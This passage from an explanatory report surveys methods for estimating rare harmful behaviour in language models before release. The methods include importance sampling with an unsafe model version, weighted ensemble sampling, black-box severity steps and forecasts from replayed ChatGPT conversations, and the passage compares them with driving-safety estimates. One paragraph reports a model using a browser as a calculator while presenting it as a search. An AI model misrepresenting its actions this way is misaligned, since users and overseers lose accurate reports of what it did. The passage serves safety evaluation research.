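Importance sampling has a more basic weakness, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls "under-coverage". The original model may reach a harmful answer by a route that the unsafe version almost never takes. Suppose the original gives one kind of harmful answer once in a million tries and another kind nine times in a million. The unsafe version gives the first kind half the time and the second kind once in a million tries. A sample of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version will almost always contain only the first kind, and the estimate will be ten times too low while looking very precise.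 About once in 1,000 such samples, the second kind will appear and make the estimate about 900 times too high. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, even though any single run would give a wrong answer.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, not the unsafe version. They pause the model partway through its answers, use its internal activity to identify beginnings that seem likely to end in harm, and spend more of the remaining samples on those. This avoids the problem of a mismatched second model, but a harm that gives no early sign could still receive too few samples.

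Outsiders who can see only a model's answers can also estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into steps of increasing severity, a method described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 1 in 1,000. At each step, the method generates new prompts similar to those that have already reached that step. It needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced excessively long answers.

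But the prompts come from an artificial distribution that the researchers build by turning random numbers into words. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which builds on Wu and Hilton's work, likewise concentrates on precise probabilities for individual events and treats forecasting from elicitation probabilities as a complementary approach.

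### Using real conversations

Methods for finding rare answers have therefore improved faster than knowledge of which queries people will send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) address this gap in knowledge by using past ChatGPT conversations. They had a new model redo the replies, much as OpenAI later did with Astra and past coding tasks. After the model's release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the real ones.

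Predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated across three releases, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was 21 times too low, was for using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted this behaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases and found it in 35.2. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulation and the real product. Without it, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

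This gives some support to Jones and colleagues' assumption that old queries resemble new ones, at least between successive versions of the same chatbot. Williams and colleagues warn against extending that assumption to models with substantially new abilities. Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour overall, their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, although they were more accurate for most of the behaviours that changed a lot.

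Simulations based on real conversations can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations more often and then correcting for the bias, which is another use of importance sampling. This would sample realistic queries more efficiently, but it would still miss dangers that arise only when people use a new ability in ways they never used the old model.

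### Testing the assumptions during a stage

An assessor can use any of these estimates as prior evidence in a Bayesian calculation, as long as the stage also tests the assumption behind it. The table lists those assumptions and what could show that they are wrong.

| Method | Assumption that replaces the missing exposure | Warning sign during a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Severity ratio | The system's serious crashes are about as deadly as human drivers' | Crashes of unusual types or at higher speeds |
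| Reconstructed crashes | The system has few new ways of killing people | A crash that a human driver would be very unlikely to cause |
| Simulated driving with reweighting | The developer has included the important dangers and knows how common they are | Dangerous situations that occur more often than expected |
| Extreme-value forecast | Real queries resemble the test queries, and the trend continues | Elicitation probabilities that rise faster than forecast |
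| Answers from an unsafe version | The unsafe version finds all the likely routes to harm | Harmful answers of a kind it never gave |

These signs can appear well before the stage is large enough to bound the harm rate. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during a release, so that a developer can see the risk growing before anyone receives a harmful answer. If a simulation predicts one serious injury per 50 million miles and the fleet causes two in its first 5 million, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of two or more would be about 0.5% if it were correct.

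Seeing no injuries over those 5 million miles would do much less to confirm the prediction. The chance of that would be 90% if the simulation was right, but still 37% if the true injury rate was ten times the predicted rate.
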